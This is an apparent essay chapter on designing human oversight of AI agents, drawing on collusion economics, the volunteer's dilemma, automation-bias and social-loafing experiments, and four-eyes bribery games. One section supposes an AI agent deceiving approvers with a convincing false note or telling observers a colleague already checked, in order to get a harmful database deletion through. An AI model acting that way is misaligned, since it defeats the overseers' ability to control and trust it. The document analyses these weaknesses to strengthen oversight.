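Laffont adds that dividing regulation among several regulators loses coordination between them, and reports an argument that specialised regulators are easier to capture. He also warns against having supervisors supervise each other, since they can trade favours. An observer and an approver who swap roles every week could do this, because each can overlook something one week and have the favour returned the next.

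He studied developing countries and concluded that separating regulators is most valuable where bribery is easy, but that the conditions that make bribery easy also make it harder to stop the separated regulators from colluding. The same probably applies to companies. A company where people routinely ignore misconduct would benefit most from a second overseer, but that overseer is also less likely to be independent there.

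### Silence without any agreement

Overseers can also fail to act without making a deal with anyone. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) and linked it to earlier work by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané on diffusion of responsibility. Suppose that *n* overseers all see the problem with the deletion. Whoever raises the alarm loses *c*, perhaps through an awkward conversation and a lost afternoon. One alarm is enough, but if nobody raises it, everyone loses *b*, which is larger than *c*. A lone overseer will therefore always act, while each overseer in a group would prefer someone else to do it.

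If the overseers are all alike and can't coordinate, the natural solution is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which everyone stays silent with the same probability *s*. For people to be willing to leave it to chance, acting and waiting must cost them the same on average. Acting costs *c* for certain. Waiting costs *b* if the other *n* − 1 people all stay silent, which has probability s^(n−1). Setting c = b·s^(n−1) gives

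s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

and the probability that all *n* people stay silent is sⁿ, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The next table gives the results when acting costs a quarter of what everyone stands to lose, so that c/b = 0.25.

| Overseers who see the problem | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

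People in larger groups hold back so much that the group as a whole becomes less reliable. They gain nothing by holding back, since each person's average loss is exactly *c*, the same as if they had always raised the alarm themselves.

Experiments support only half of this. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play the game in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but contrary to the theory, cases in which nobody volunteered became rarer. The researchers can explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices in the model, and they also found that some people volunteer much more readily than others. A modest departure from the theory can reverse the trend. If each of ten overseers acted 30% of the time instead of the predicted 14%, all ten would fail to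 act in only about 3% of cases, half the figure for two overseers. *Let George Do It* also notes that it isn't hard to find large social groups that have overcome their free-rider problems.

The game is therefore weak evidence that a larger group will more often let a bad deletion through, and better evidence that each overseer will do less. It also suggests two fairly simple remedies. One is to make the alarm easier to raise. If the burden of acting equaled 1% of the potential loss instead of 25%, the chance that five people all stayed silent would fall from 18% to 0.3%, even in the pessimistic equilibrium.

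Overseers can also settle in advance who should act. The game has equilibria in which one particular person always raises the alarm and the rest rely on them, and a duty roster can pick that person. Differences between people may have the same effect without a roster. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) uses the game to study who confronts a rule-breaker when one objection is enough. Its title indicates that groups of unlike people avoid the problem of everyone waiting for someone else, presumably because the person who finds it easiest to object, or has the most to lose, is the obvious one to act. This favours giving overseers distinct roles over giving several people the same one.

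### Shared rewards and shared blame

The volunteer's dilemma is about a single alarm, but most oversight consists of routine effort, which is harder to observe. In his 1982 article *Moral Hazard in Teams*, the economist Bengt Holmström considered a team that divides everything it produces among its members, when nobody can observe who contributed what. He proved that no way of dividing the proceeds will lead every member to put in the efficient amount of effort, because each member bears the full burden of their own work but receives only part of what it adds.

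Suppose that each month, careful checking takes effort that an overseer values at 3 and prevents losses of 8 on average. The checking is worth doing. But if four overseers equally share a bonus that shrinks with the company's losses, each gets back only 2 of the 8 that their own checking saves. That is less than the 3 they put in, so none of them will check carefully.

Holmström's remedy is to let the overseers' shares of a loss add up to more than the loss itself. If each overseer bears the full loss, each compares a loss of 8 with a checking cost of 3 and does the checking. The four overseers then pay a total of four dollars for every dollar of damage, so someone outside the team, usually the employer, has to collect the extra three. This resembles the claim by Baum and colleagues that responsibility is not a pie, although Holmström's shares are in money and theirs are in duties to answer.

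Joint penalties meant to discourage laziness also give overseers a motive to collude. If all four overseers lose their bonus whenever a database disappears, they all have a reason to hide the incident. The company may do better to measure people individually, for example by recording who opened the database's log before approving a request.

The company can also reward overseers for finding different things. Laffont describes a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole in which one person looks for reasons in favour of a project and another looks for reasons against it. Suppose instead that one person looks for both and is paid only when there is a decision one way or the other. After finding a reason in favour, that person has no incentive to keep searching, since a reason against would cancel it out and leave them unpaid. The company could therefore pay the observer for finding reasons not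 to delete.

### An AI agent that persuades instead of paying

An AI agent may know a great deal that its overseers don't, which is what makes the worker in Tirole's model dangerous, but it usually has no money of its own. In these models, if the agent has nothing to offer, even a faint sense of duty is enough to keep an overseer from colluding. What it can offer depends on its access. An agent that can send payments could in principle bribe an overseer with the company's money, and one that does an overseer's paperwork could make that person's work easier or harder.

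The people around an AI agent can still bribe one another. An engineer who edits the agent's instructions and pays the observer to ignore the result is in the same position as Tirole's worker, using the agent as a tool. The points about separate evidence, random audits and comparing reports therefore apply directly to these people.

An approver who takes a bribe knows that the database is live and approves the deletion anyway, but one whom the agent has misled believes that it's idle. The threat of punishment does little to the misled approver, who sees nothing to confess. If the agent misled both auditors in the prisoner's dilemma, they would both sincerely report that all was well, and nobody would look any further because the reports agreed.

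The limit on bribery also doesn't apply to an AI agent that persuades overseers with a written note. The engineer couldn't afford to bribe the second observer because both payments had to come out of the same 10. An AI agent can write a convincing note with almost no effort and send it to ten people as easily as to one. The note is then a shared cause of error, which higher pay doesn't remove. Rewards can still help indirectly if they make it worthwhile for the approver to open the log and see the recent orders.

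Planting harmful requests as tests can help the company work out which problem it has, which matters because the remedies differ. An approver who catches harmful requests when the agent's note is accurate, but passes them when the note is false, is relying too much on the note. One who misses both kinds probably isn't reading them. An approver who colludes with a colleague may catch every planted request and let through only what that colleague wants, and so would do very well on these tests. To detect collusion, someone has to check who stood to gain from the harmful requests the approver let through.

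An AI agent might also keep an observer silent without arguing for the deletion, by reporting that the approver has already looked into it. In the volunteer's dilemma with c/b at 0.25, an observer does better by staying silent if they think there is more than a 75% chance that someone else will act, and a confident message from the agent could easily raise their estimate above that. A company can guard against this fairly easily by having observers learn what their colleagues have done directly from those colleagues or from the approval system's own records, and never from the agent.

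## Experiments in which two people monitor one automated system

When psychologists first measured how much less effort people make in groups, they used tasks far simpler than overseeing software. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979) had blindfolded students shout as loudly as they could while headphones played a recording of other people shouting. On some trials, a student shouted alone but believed others were shouting too, so any drop in volume had to come from trying less hard. With one imagined partner, students shouted 82% as intensely as when they believed they were alone, and with five, 74%. One explanation Latane and colleagues offer is that nobody can credit or blame an individual for a group's noise.

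Overseers have to notice things, which takes attention more than force. In 1989, Harkins and Szymanski studied a task closer to oversight, in which people watched a computer screen for brief flashes. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

### Pairs who shared a faulty aid

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes experiments in which students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. An automated aid announced most of these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

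Skitka counted omission errors, in which a student failed to respond to an event that the aid had not announced, and commission errors, in which a student followed an instruction from the aid that the gauges or the map contradicted. An observer who overlooks a dangerous deletion because the AI agent raised no alarm makes an omission error. An approver makes a commission error by signing off because the agent wrote in its note that the database was idle, even though the database's log shows recent orders.

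In the first experiment, 80 students worked alone, half of them with the aid and half without. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, and those without it missed 0.18. The aid still improved performance overall, with students who had it responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. But they stopped watching for events it left out, even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. A person working alone with an automated aid may therefore already be loafing, as people sometimes do with a human partner.

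Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, comparing 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through a list of multiplications that simulated a co-pilot's other duties. Out of six opportunities for each type of error, crews averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either.

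This result is more informative than many findings of no difference because the experiment, with 48 crews of each kind, would very probably have detected the improvement expected from a second careful monitor. If a student working alone misses two of the six unannounced events, that student and an equally careful, independent partner should together miss only about 0.7 on average. In their 2000 journal article on the experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick describe teams and solo performers as equally likely to make both kinds of error.

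It is harder to tell why the second person didn't help. The co-pilot may have loafed, but the two students also looked at the same display with the same aid, so the aid could mislead them both. The division of roles may also have mattered, because a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to get the pilot to press the button, so the setup was not a full veto design. Cymek and colleagues point out that it is difficult to say whether loafing was to blame, because nobody recorded how closely each student watched the gauges.

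Training did reduce commission errors. Students told by Skitka that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six bad ones. Those told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who were also taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed only 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors, perhaps because even a suspicious person has no cue to look for a problem when the aid gives no instruction to check.

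The trained students still followed more than two fifths of the bad instructions, though a company might conclude that an hour of training is better value than a second approver. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals. Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate".

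Professional pilots make the same errors. In a companion study to Skitka's student experiment, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center tested two-pilot crews in a flight simulator and found automation bias there too. The study shows that a second professional doesn't eliminate the problem, but it can't show whether one reduces it, because no pilots flew alone for comparison. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all the pilots in one test shut down an engine because of a false fire message, though they said that such a message alone would not justify doing so.

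### How much checking people leave to a partner

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin measured loafing by recording every check participants made. Each participant plays an operator in the control room of a chemical plant, with three tasks on one screen. Two tasks keep the participant busy with mental arithmetic for ordering chemicals and with opening and closing valves to change a coolant. In the third, an automated system reports the state of a reaction chamber, for example that its temperature is high, along with its planned response. The participant can accept the report unchecked or click to see the raw readings. Two readings define each state, so a full check takes two clicks.

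Domeinski, Wagner, Schoebel and Manzey (2007) compared people who monitored automation alone with people who believed that a crewmate was monitoring it too. According to Cymek and colleagues, those with a crewmate checked the automation significantly less and had a higher risk of omission errors. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) found the same pattern among 46 participants, some of whom missed unexpected failures.

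Neither experiment showed whether two lax overseers are worse than one careful one. The participants who worked alone performed so well that pairs could hardly have done better, and neither research team compared a pair's combined performance with a single person's.

Cymek and colleagues made that comparison in 2016 with 36 people, all but one of them students. Each received 144 reports from the automation over about 48 minutes. Some worked alone. The others each met a partner, who then sat at the next workstation behind a partition. These pairs were told that they shared responsibility for the monitoring and that only the team's performance would count. They were also told that an error caught by one partner would count as caught for both, so in effect they believed they were in a veto design.

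The partners could not see each other's checks and were told not to talk. The researchers later combined the partners' records, counting a report as checked if at least one partner had fully checked it. The last two rows of the table are calculations for comparison.

| | Reports fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| One person who believed they had a partner | 85 | 59% |
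| Both partners' checks combined | 125 | 87% |
| Two people at the solo rate, checking independently | 137 | 95% |
| Two people at the reduced rate, checking independently | 119 | 83% |

People who believed they had a partner checked a quarter less, a statistically significant difference. The difference between 125 and 112 was not significant (p = 0.18), so a gap at least this large would appear almost one time in five even if pairs had no real advantage. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person.

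The figures fit a milder conclusion at least as well, that loafing cut the expected gain from a second person by about half. Two people who kept up the solo rate would have covered 137 reports, 25 more than one person, but the pairs covered only 13 more. If the two groups were the same size, there were only nine pairs, too few to distinguish half the expected gain from none. "Four eyes see no more than two" is therefore a stronger claim than this experiment can support.

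The last row of the table helps show whether a common cause led partners to skip the same reports. Two people who each checked 59% of reports, with no tendency to skip the same ones, would together have covered about 119. The pairs covered 125, a difference that may well be chance, so they show no sign of neglecting the same reports. Their whole shortfall came from each person checking fewer reports. This makes sense because the partners worked separately and nothing in the task made particular reports seem safe to ignore. A reassuring note from an AI agent could make particular items seem safe to ignore.

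The trend over time is less encouraging than the totals. Pairs clearly outperformed single operators in the first two of the twelve blocks, but their advantage nearly vanished for most of the remaining session. People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with partners checked slightly less. Much of the narrowing came from improvement among the people working alone, who could reach at most twelve checks per block. Still, an approver's job lasts months, and a company that tried a two-person rule for an afternoon could easily overestimate its value.

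The participants' own answers would not have revealed the problem either. Those with partners understood that they were not solely responsible for the monitoring, but they reported about as much motivation as participants without partners and felt no less liable for the result. Because the automation never failed in this experiment, the figures measure how much participants checked it, not how many failures they would have caught.

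### Expecting to hear one's own score

Two of the Berlin experiments tested a remedy that follows from Latane's explanation of loafing. If people make less effort because nobody can tell who did what, then measuring each person separately and telling them so in advance should help. In 2013, Manzey and colleagues told one group that they had a crewmate and that the researchers would track each member's monitoring and report it back. This group loafed less than participants who had a crewmate but expected no such report.

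Cymek followed this up in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which reports two experiments and includes actual automation failures. Participants worked alone or with a partner. Some of those with a partner learned that only the team's performance would be evaluated, while the rest expected individual feedback after the experiment.

Participants who expected only a team evaluation made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Even when Cymek combined the partners' results, the pair did no better than one person. Partners who expected individual feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and as pairs they had an advantage over a single person.

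A second overseer can still be useful even if working in a pair makes each person catch 25% fewer failures. By the break-even formula for independent pairs, that loss cancels the pair's advantage only if a person working alone catches at least about 89% of failures. In the Berlin experiments, then, either people working alone caught close to 89%, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or pairs had a modest advantage that the experiments were too small to confirm. A company whose approvers catch far less than 89% alone would still benefit from adding a second approver, even with this much loafing.

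The feedback was to come only after the experiment, so the participants kept up their effort because they expected it. The software company could easily create a similar expectation by telling each approver that it will send them a monthly record of the logs they opened and the planted harmful requests they caught. It wouldn't have to cut anyone's bonus. But the participants expected feedback only once, at the end of a single session. An approver may well respond differently after receiving twelve good monthly reports, or after noticing that nobody else reads them.

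Work with pilots shows that holding people accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make omission and commission errors, and varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance. The imposed accountability made no significant difference. In a later analysis of the data, however, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors.

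The second finding is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. It therefore gives a company little reason to think that naming someone the owner of an AI agent will make that person feel accountable.

Individual feedback succeeded in Berlin while imposed accountability failed with Mosier's pilots, possibly because the pilots were already working alone and had no partner to make them reduce their effort. In Cymek's experiments, feedback brought people with partners back to the level of people working alone, but no higher. If this explanation is right, individual feedback should accompany the addition of a second overseer, but should not be expected to improve a single overseer's performance.

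Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, when explaining their decisions, tended to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that were not there. This could explain why some pilots shut down an engine because of one message while believing they would want more evidence. Asking people afterwards why they allowed an action is also less useful as a result, since an approver may sincerely remember seeing an empty log when they had not. The company should compare the answer with the database's record of who opened what.

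### Checking after someone else

The Berlin partners worked side by side on the same reports, but a second approver often sees a request only after the first has finished with it. Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement in 2022 with two people who checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. According to the summary in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a later study from the same university, second checkers who found that the first person made almost no mistakes checked less and less often, and therefore missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

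The second checkers had some reason to relax. If the first person catches 98 of 100 defects, only two are left, and most of the second person's work will turn up nothing. Checking less carefully may be sensible when a defect costs a few euros, but not when the remaining defect could be the deletion of every customer's orders. A second checker who judges the work by how often they find something will misjudge how much care it needs. The result also supports the concern about telling an auditor that a colleague has already passed the file.

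One response is to hide the first checker's decisions from the second checker, as an independent check requires. The second checker then can't copy those decisions or watch a colleague build up a flawless record.

But the 2016 experiment suggests that blinding won't stop loafing. The partners sat behind a partition and learned nothing about each other's results, yet they still did a quarter less checking than people working alone, so merely knowing they had a partner was enough to reduce their effort. A company probably has to combine blinding with individual feedback if it wants to maintain effort as well as keep the first person's judgement from influencing the second's.

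Hiding the first approver's decision from the second also takes more than deleting a name from a form. If the company forwards only the requests that the first approver accepted, the second approver knows that each one was accepted. The company could instead send each request to both people at the same time, or forward some of the refused requests as well, unmarked, so that the second approver can't tell what the first one decided.

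*Lean back or lean in?* studies a situation closer to overseeing an AI agent, because the first checker was a machine. In the experiment, 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and bad soldering. Each picture was blurred except inside a small window that the student moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the board the student looked at and for how long. Students in the team condition first watched a robot arm called Panda appear to photograph and inspect circuit boards, and heard it working behind a partition. They then received boards with red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The other students searched unmarked boards alone.

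The robot marked the first 240 pictures perfectly but missed five defects in the last 80. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of these five defects, while students working after the robot found 3.30.

The two groups searched equally hard by every available measure. Both uncovered around nine tenths of each board and took about 19 seconds per picture at the start and 11 by the end. Afterwards, both said they had put in a lot of effort, felt responsible and done a very good job. *Lean back or lean in?* attributes the difference to looking without seeing, in which people keep searching as usual but pay less attention to what they are looking at. It cites an earlier experiment in which pilots looked at the display showing their aircraft's automatic mode but failed to notice that the mode was wrong.

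This complicates the case for individual feedback. An approver who knows the company counts how often they open the log can open it every time and take in nothing. It is harder to catch planted harmful requests without paying attention, so the company should give more weight to the number of those requests caught than to the number of logs opened.

The evidence for the difference is modest. The reported p-value of about 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility that the team does worse. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The researchers had predicted the direction, so a one-sided test is defensible, but the experiment needs to be repeated with a larger sample. It's also unclear whether the difference reflects loafing. Students who had seen 240 perfectly marked boards may have learned to trust the marks, as people do with reliable machines, and the red circles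 may have drawn their eyes away from everything else.

The experiment also does not show that the robot made inspection worse. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left those marks in place, robot and student together found about 94, or 98%, whereas students working alone found about 80% over the whole session. Of the five defects the robot missed, the students working with it let through 1.7 on average, whereas a student who stayed as alert as those working alone would have let through less than one. This trade-off would be excellent for most products, but with an AI agent that has access to a live database, the few errors that the machine misses may be the only ones that matter.

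In an earlier experiment, Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) found no measurable loafing with a robot. Participants worked alone, with another person or with a robot to pack cotton balls into gift bags. They filled about as many bags correctly in each case, though they tended to report less effort with the robot. Loafing may do the most damage in work like oversight, because people can't see how attentively they are looking, whereas they can see at once whether a bag is full.

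### Differences between the laboratory and an AI agent's overseers

The Berlin researchers measured loafing almost entirely in students, in sessions of an hour or two, and it is not obvious whether this led them to overestimate or underestimate it. People tend to make an effort when they know researchers are observing them. Cymek told Robohub, in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, that the laboratory setting was the main limitation and that the next step was to test skilled workers in real workplaces. The researchers expect larger losses of motivation there, on long shifts with routine tasks and little feedback.

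On the other hand, students have no careers or customers to lose. The loafing groups were also told that only the team's performance would count, which is more permissive than a workplace where each approver's name stays attached to each approval. The chemical plant tasks kept participants busy with other work, and Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automation for a person's attention. Until boredom sets in, an approver who only reviews requests may slacken less than one who fits reviews in between meetings.

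Unlike real partners, the Berlin pairs could not talk, and most never learned how their partner was doing. Talking might let one overseer alert the other to a suspicious request, or it might lead both to agree that the agent is usually right. Skitka's crews shared a task and a display and did no better than individuals, but their roles were unequal, so they are a poor test of two people who can each refuse a request.

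The largest difference between these experiments and the oversight of AI agents is in the automation. In the experiments, it issued short statements about a temperature or a gauge, which people could always check on the same screen or within a click or two. An AI agent can give reasons for a request and answer questions about it, and checking those reasons may take an hour. If adding a second overseer doesn't help when a bare instruction from fallible automation misleads both people, it is unlikely to help more when the agent gives a well-argued false explanation. This is an inference, because none of these experiments included automation that gave reasons for its statements.

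*Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) examines people overseeing AI agents individually, not in pairs. Some of the agents' work contained silent defects, which had no visible sign. Participants often missed these defects and then expressed high confidence, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not correct that confidence. Those who detected a defect tended to have spent longer on the task.

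A visible failure seemed to make people more alert for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and *Looks Fine to Me* calls the evidence suggestive. But if alertness fades that quickly, planting a harmful request once a month would measure how well an approver performs without doing much to keep them alert. The expectation of individual feedback lasted at least through a whole session in Berlin, so it is the better candidate for maintaining effort. An experiment with two approvers and one AI agent could compare planted requests with expected feedback.

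## Experiments on whether joint decisions reduce bribery and dishonesty

The participants in the Berlin experiments had nothing to gain from letting an error through. To test whether a second person also protects against people who profit from a bad decision, economists have had students play bribery games for small sums of real money. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found that pairs of officials completed more corrupt deals than officials who decided alone, although anti-corruption bodies have long recommended the four-eyes principle of having two people decide together.

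### Two officials who could each block the deal

In Schikora's game, a client starts with 12 units of money and decides how much to offer an official. The experimenter triples whatever the client sends. An official who rejects the offer keeps only the original amount, and the rest goes to the public. An official who accepts it keeps the tripled sum and then decides whether to do the client a favour, which gives the client 16 units but costs the official 4 and the public 24. If the official takes the money but doesn't do the favour, the public loses only 4.

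Suppose the official also starts with 12 and the client offers 5. If the official accepts and delivers the favour, both end the round with 23. If the official accepts but does nothing, the official ends with 27 and the client with 7. In a single round, a selfish official would therefore always cheat the client, and a client who expected this would offer nothing. Corruption pays only if the two come to trust each other, so Schikora had the same people play together for ten rounds. The 192 participants read neutral instructions that mentioned transfers but not bribes. In most sessions the "public" was other participants, and in two it was a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

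When two officials decided together, they first voted separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute before a final vote. If that vote was also split, the corrupt choice failed, so either official could veto it.

Two officials who share a decision usually share the bribe too. To separate the effects of sharing each, Schikora gave each official the full tripled bribe in one version of the experiment and split both the bribe and the cost of the favour between them in another.

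| Who decided | Bribe | Corrupt deals completed |
|---|---|---|
| One official with one client | Full | 25% |
| One official who alternated between two clients | Full | 25% |
| Two officials jointly | Full amount to each | 47% |
| Two officials jointly | Split between them | 42% |

If each official in a pair had independently favoured the deal 25% of the time, both would have agreed about 6% of the time. The experiment was small, with 16 pairs receiving full bribes and 12 splitting them, but both groups completed significantly more corrupt deals than officials deciding alone.

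The rate fell only from 47% to 42% when the bribe was split, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The drop may have been small partly because clients facing a split raised their average offer from 3.58 to 4.15 units.

These percentages are only a rough measure of honesty, because Schikora counts a deal as corrupt only if the client gets the favour. An official who takes the bribe and does nothing therefore counts the same as one who rejects it. Pairs and single officials did not differ significantly in how they responded to the initial offer. The difference arose mainly in the last stage, where pairs more often delivered the favour. So pairs seem to have been more reliable once bribed, but not necessarily more willing to take a bribe. The distinction matters for the company with the database, because an approver who takes the engineer's money and then refuses the deletion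 has acted dishonestly but still prevented the loss of the orders.

Pairs also responded more strongly to the size of the offer. In Schikora's statistical model, full-bribe pairs have a 17% chance of completing the deal when offered 3 units, slightly below the 20% for a single official. For an offer of 8, the figures are 72% and 56%. Schikora interprets this as a strategy of refusing poor offers and rewarding generous ones so that clients will keep paying more.

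### How the officials gave up their veto

The veto protected so little in Schikora's experiment because officials who first voted no often changed their votes. In pairs that received full bribes, the officials initially disagreed in 51 of 160 deals. The objecting official could have blocked any of these by continuing to vote no, but the client got the favour in 37. In pairs that split the bribe, the client got the favour in 49 of 93 disagreements.

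The problem lay more in what happened after the officials disagreed than in how many officials there were. Both officials favoured the corrupt deal on the first vote in only 24% of cases with full bribes and 22% with split ones. If the first vote had been final, pairs would have completed about as many corrupt deals as single officials. This assumes that people would have voted the same way knowing that the first vote counted, which they might not have.

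Even if the first vote had been final, the rate would have been far above the 6% expected from independent officials. Both members of a pair saw the same offers from the same client and could remember what they had agreed in earlier rounds, so their first votes were already linked, much as two approvers' errors are linked when both read the same note.

The officials' messages suggest how those who wanted the deal got their way. Of the 28 pairs, 22 used the chat, and Schikora sorted their messages into 132 statements. More than half concerned making money from the client over the remaining rounds. Usually one official urged the other to deliver the favour so that offers would continue, but sometimes one proposed refusing once to get a larger bribe next time. Only about 12% of statements mentioned harm to others, and most of those also included an argument about profit. When someone raised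 the harm, an argument for continuing to deal with the client followed in more than three quarters of cases, and 82% of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

Schikora concludes that the official with the better plan for making money tends to win the argument. The messages fit this explanation, but they come only from pairs that had already disagreed twice. Some officials also gave in on the second vote, before they could exchange messages. The experiment had no comparison group of pairs who couldn't chat, so we can't tell how much chatting contributed.

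### Pairs who can talk and pairs who can't

Other experiments with the four-eyes principle have produced conflicting results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared groups with individuals in Germany and China. *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015) lists 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai. Groups were more corrupt than individuals in both countries, whether offering or receiving bribes. The one exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups than alone. All-female groups were the most honest in Germany, but in China mixed groups were more inclined to corruption than all-male or all-female groups. Because the patterns differed between the two countries, a company would have little basis for choosing its approvers by gender.

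Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, placed the second person on the briber's side. This reduced bribes when people played repeatedly but made no difference in a single round. The single-round result is puzzling, because two people who must both agree to pay should pay less often than one. Either being in a pair made each of them readier to pay, or the experiment was too small to detect the difference.

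Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, noticed that group members could talk to each other in the two experiments where groups were more corrupt, but not in the one where the second person helped. Horten then tested the effect of talking. A firm could offer a fixed bribe to two officials, and the deal went ahead only if both accepted. In one version the officials decided in silence, and in the other they could chat for 30 seconds first. New groups formed in each of the five rounds, so partners had little chance to build trust.

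| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Individual officials who accepted | 50% | 52% |
| Both accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Both rejected | 25% | 38% |
| One accepted and one rejected | 50% | 21% |

Talking barely changed how often individuals accepted a bribe. Without it, both people in a pair accepted 25% of the time, exactly the rate expected if each independently accepts half the time. With it, they mostly made the same decision, and both accepted 41% of the time. A veto is useful mainly when one person would approve something the other would refuse, and talking made these cases much rarer. Talking could therefore weaken the control that two approvers provide, even if neither becomes less honest.

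Horten's experiment comes from a student seminar paper and deserves less weight than the others. The 177 participants received snacks instead of money, and the experimenter represented the harm to society by tearing up a blank sheet of paper. Firms also offered fewer bribes when the officials could talk. With chat, officials jointly accepted 22% of all the bribes that firms could have offered, compared with 17% without chat, a gap small enough to be chance. Horten did not include officials who decided alone, so the experiment shows that talking weakens a veto, but not that a pair who talk are worse than one person.

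Later research supports the concern about talking. Aarhus University's *Communication increases collaborative corruption* describes two experiments in which communication increased joint dishonesty, even when participants only made casual conversation unrelated to the task. Mathilde Tønnesen, one of the researchers, suggests in Aarhus University's *Communication encourages groups to cheat* that talking may make people feel more connected and therefore more motivated to cheat together. That would mean forbidding approvers to discuss a request is not enough if they still chat about other things.

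It is less clear whether honest or dishonest people tend to persuade the other side in these conversations. Krasteva (2025) argues in *What Do You Recommend?* that in teams that report budgets, honest members are more likely than dishonest ones to adjust to what they think their teammates do. Honest members would then give way more often, as they did in Schikora's pairs. But in Horten's experiment, talking increased joint rejections almost as much as joint acceptances. The two games differ in what officials lost by refusing a favour. Schikora's gave up future income from the same client, whereas Horten's met new partners each round and had no real money to lose.

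An intermediary can also defeat the four-eyes principle, even if the overseers never talk. In another laboratory bribery game, the principle significantly reduced corruption by making the outcome more uncertain, but an intermediary who knew the lowest bribe the official would accept removed the entire benefit. At the software company, an intermediary who has learned what each approver lets through could help a dishonest engineer in the same way. The approval system would be safer if it chose the approvers at random after the engineer submitted the request.

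### Lying when both partners profit

In bribery games, someone outside the pair offers the money. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied a simpler temptation, in which two people could earn more by lying. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw that report, then did the same. If the reported numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros, so two reported sixes paid €6 to each. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds, and nobody could check the rolls.

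Honest players would report matching numbers one time in six. Weisel and Shalvi compared this rate with how often players reported matches under several payment rules. They tested 20 pairs under each rule, as well as 36 people who each played both parts.

| Arrangement | Rounds with matching numbers |
|---|---|
| Expected from honest reports | 16.7% |
| Both players earn the number reported | 81.5% |
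| One person plays both parts | 55% |
| Second player earns only €1 for any match | 61% |
| Second player earns €1 whether or not the numbers match | 41.5% |

People lied a great deal on their own, but they lied more when they had a partner with the same interest. Making the second player's pay independent of the result halved the number of matches. Matches were still well above chance, so some second players lied purely for their partner's benefit. An approver who gains nothing from a deletion may also let it through as a favour to the colleague who wants it.

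Changing the first player's pay had almost the same effect as changing the second's, although only the second player could ensure that the numbers matched. A company that removes the approver's reward for saying yes should therefore also check what the observer and relayer stand to gain.

The second player nearly had a veto, since an honest report would have prevented payment in five rounds out of six. When both players earned the number reported, half of the second players reported a match in all 20 rounds. Five first players reported a six every time, and their partners always matched them. Among the other 15 pairs, only five second players always reported a match. Weisel and Shalvi think people treat a partner's blatant lie as an invitation to lie too. The sample is small, and each player could see the other's reports, so each may have influenced the other. But the result is another reason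 to hide the first approver's decision from the second, who might otherwise learn what the first is willing to overlook.

In a further experiment in Britain, Weisel and Shalvi got similar results, and doubling the payments made no difference. Lying fell somewhat when everyone received an extra £2 per round regardless of the outcome, though the drop was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). A public atlas of replications lists one attempt by other researchers to replicate Weisel and Shalvi's work, with a mixed outcome. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) report on that attempt in *The collaborative roots of corruption?* and stress the importance of context.

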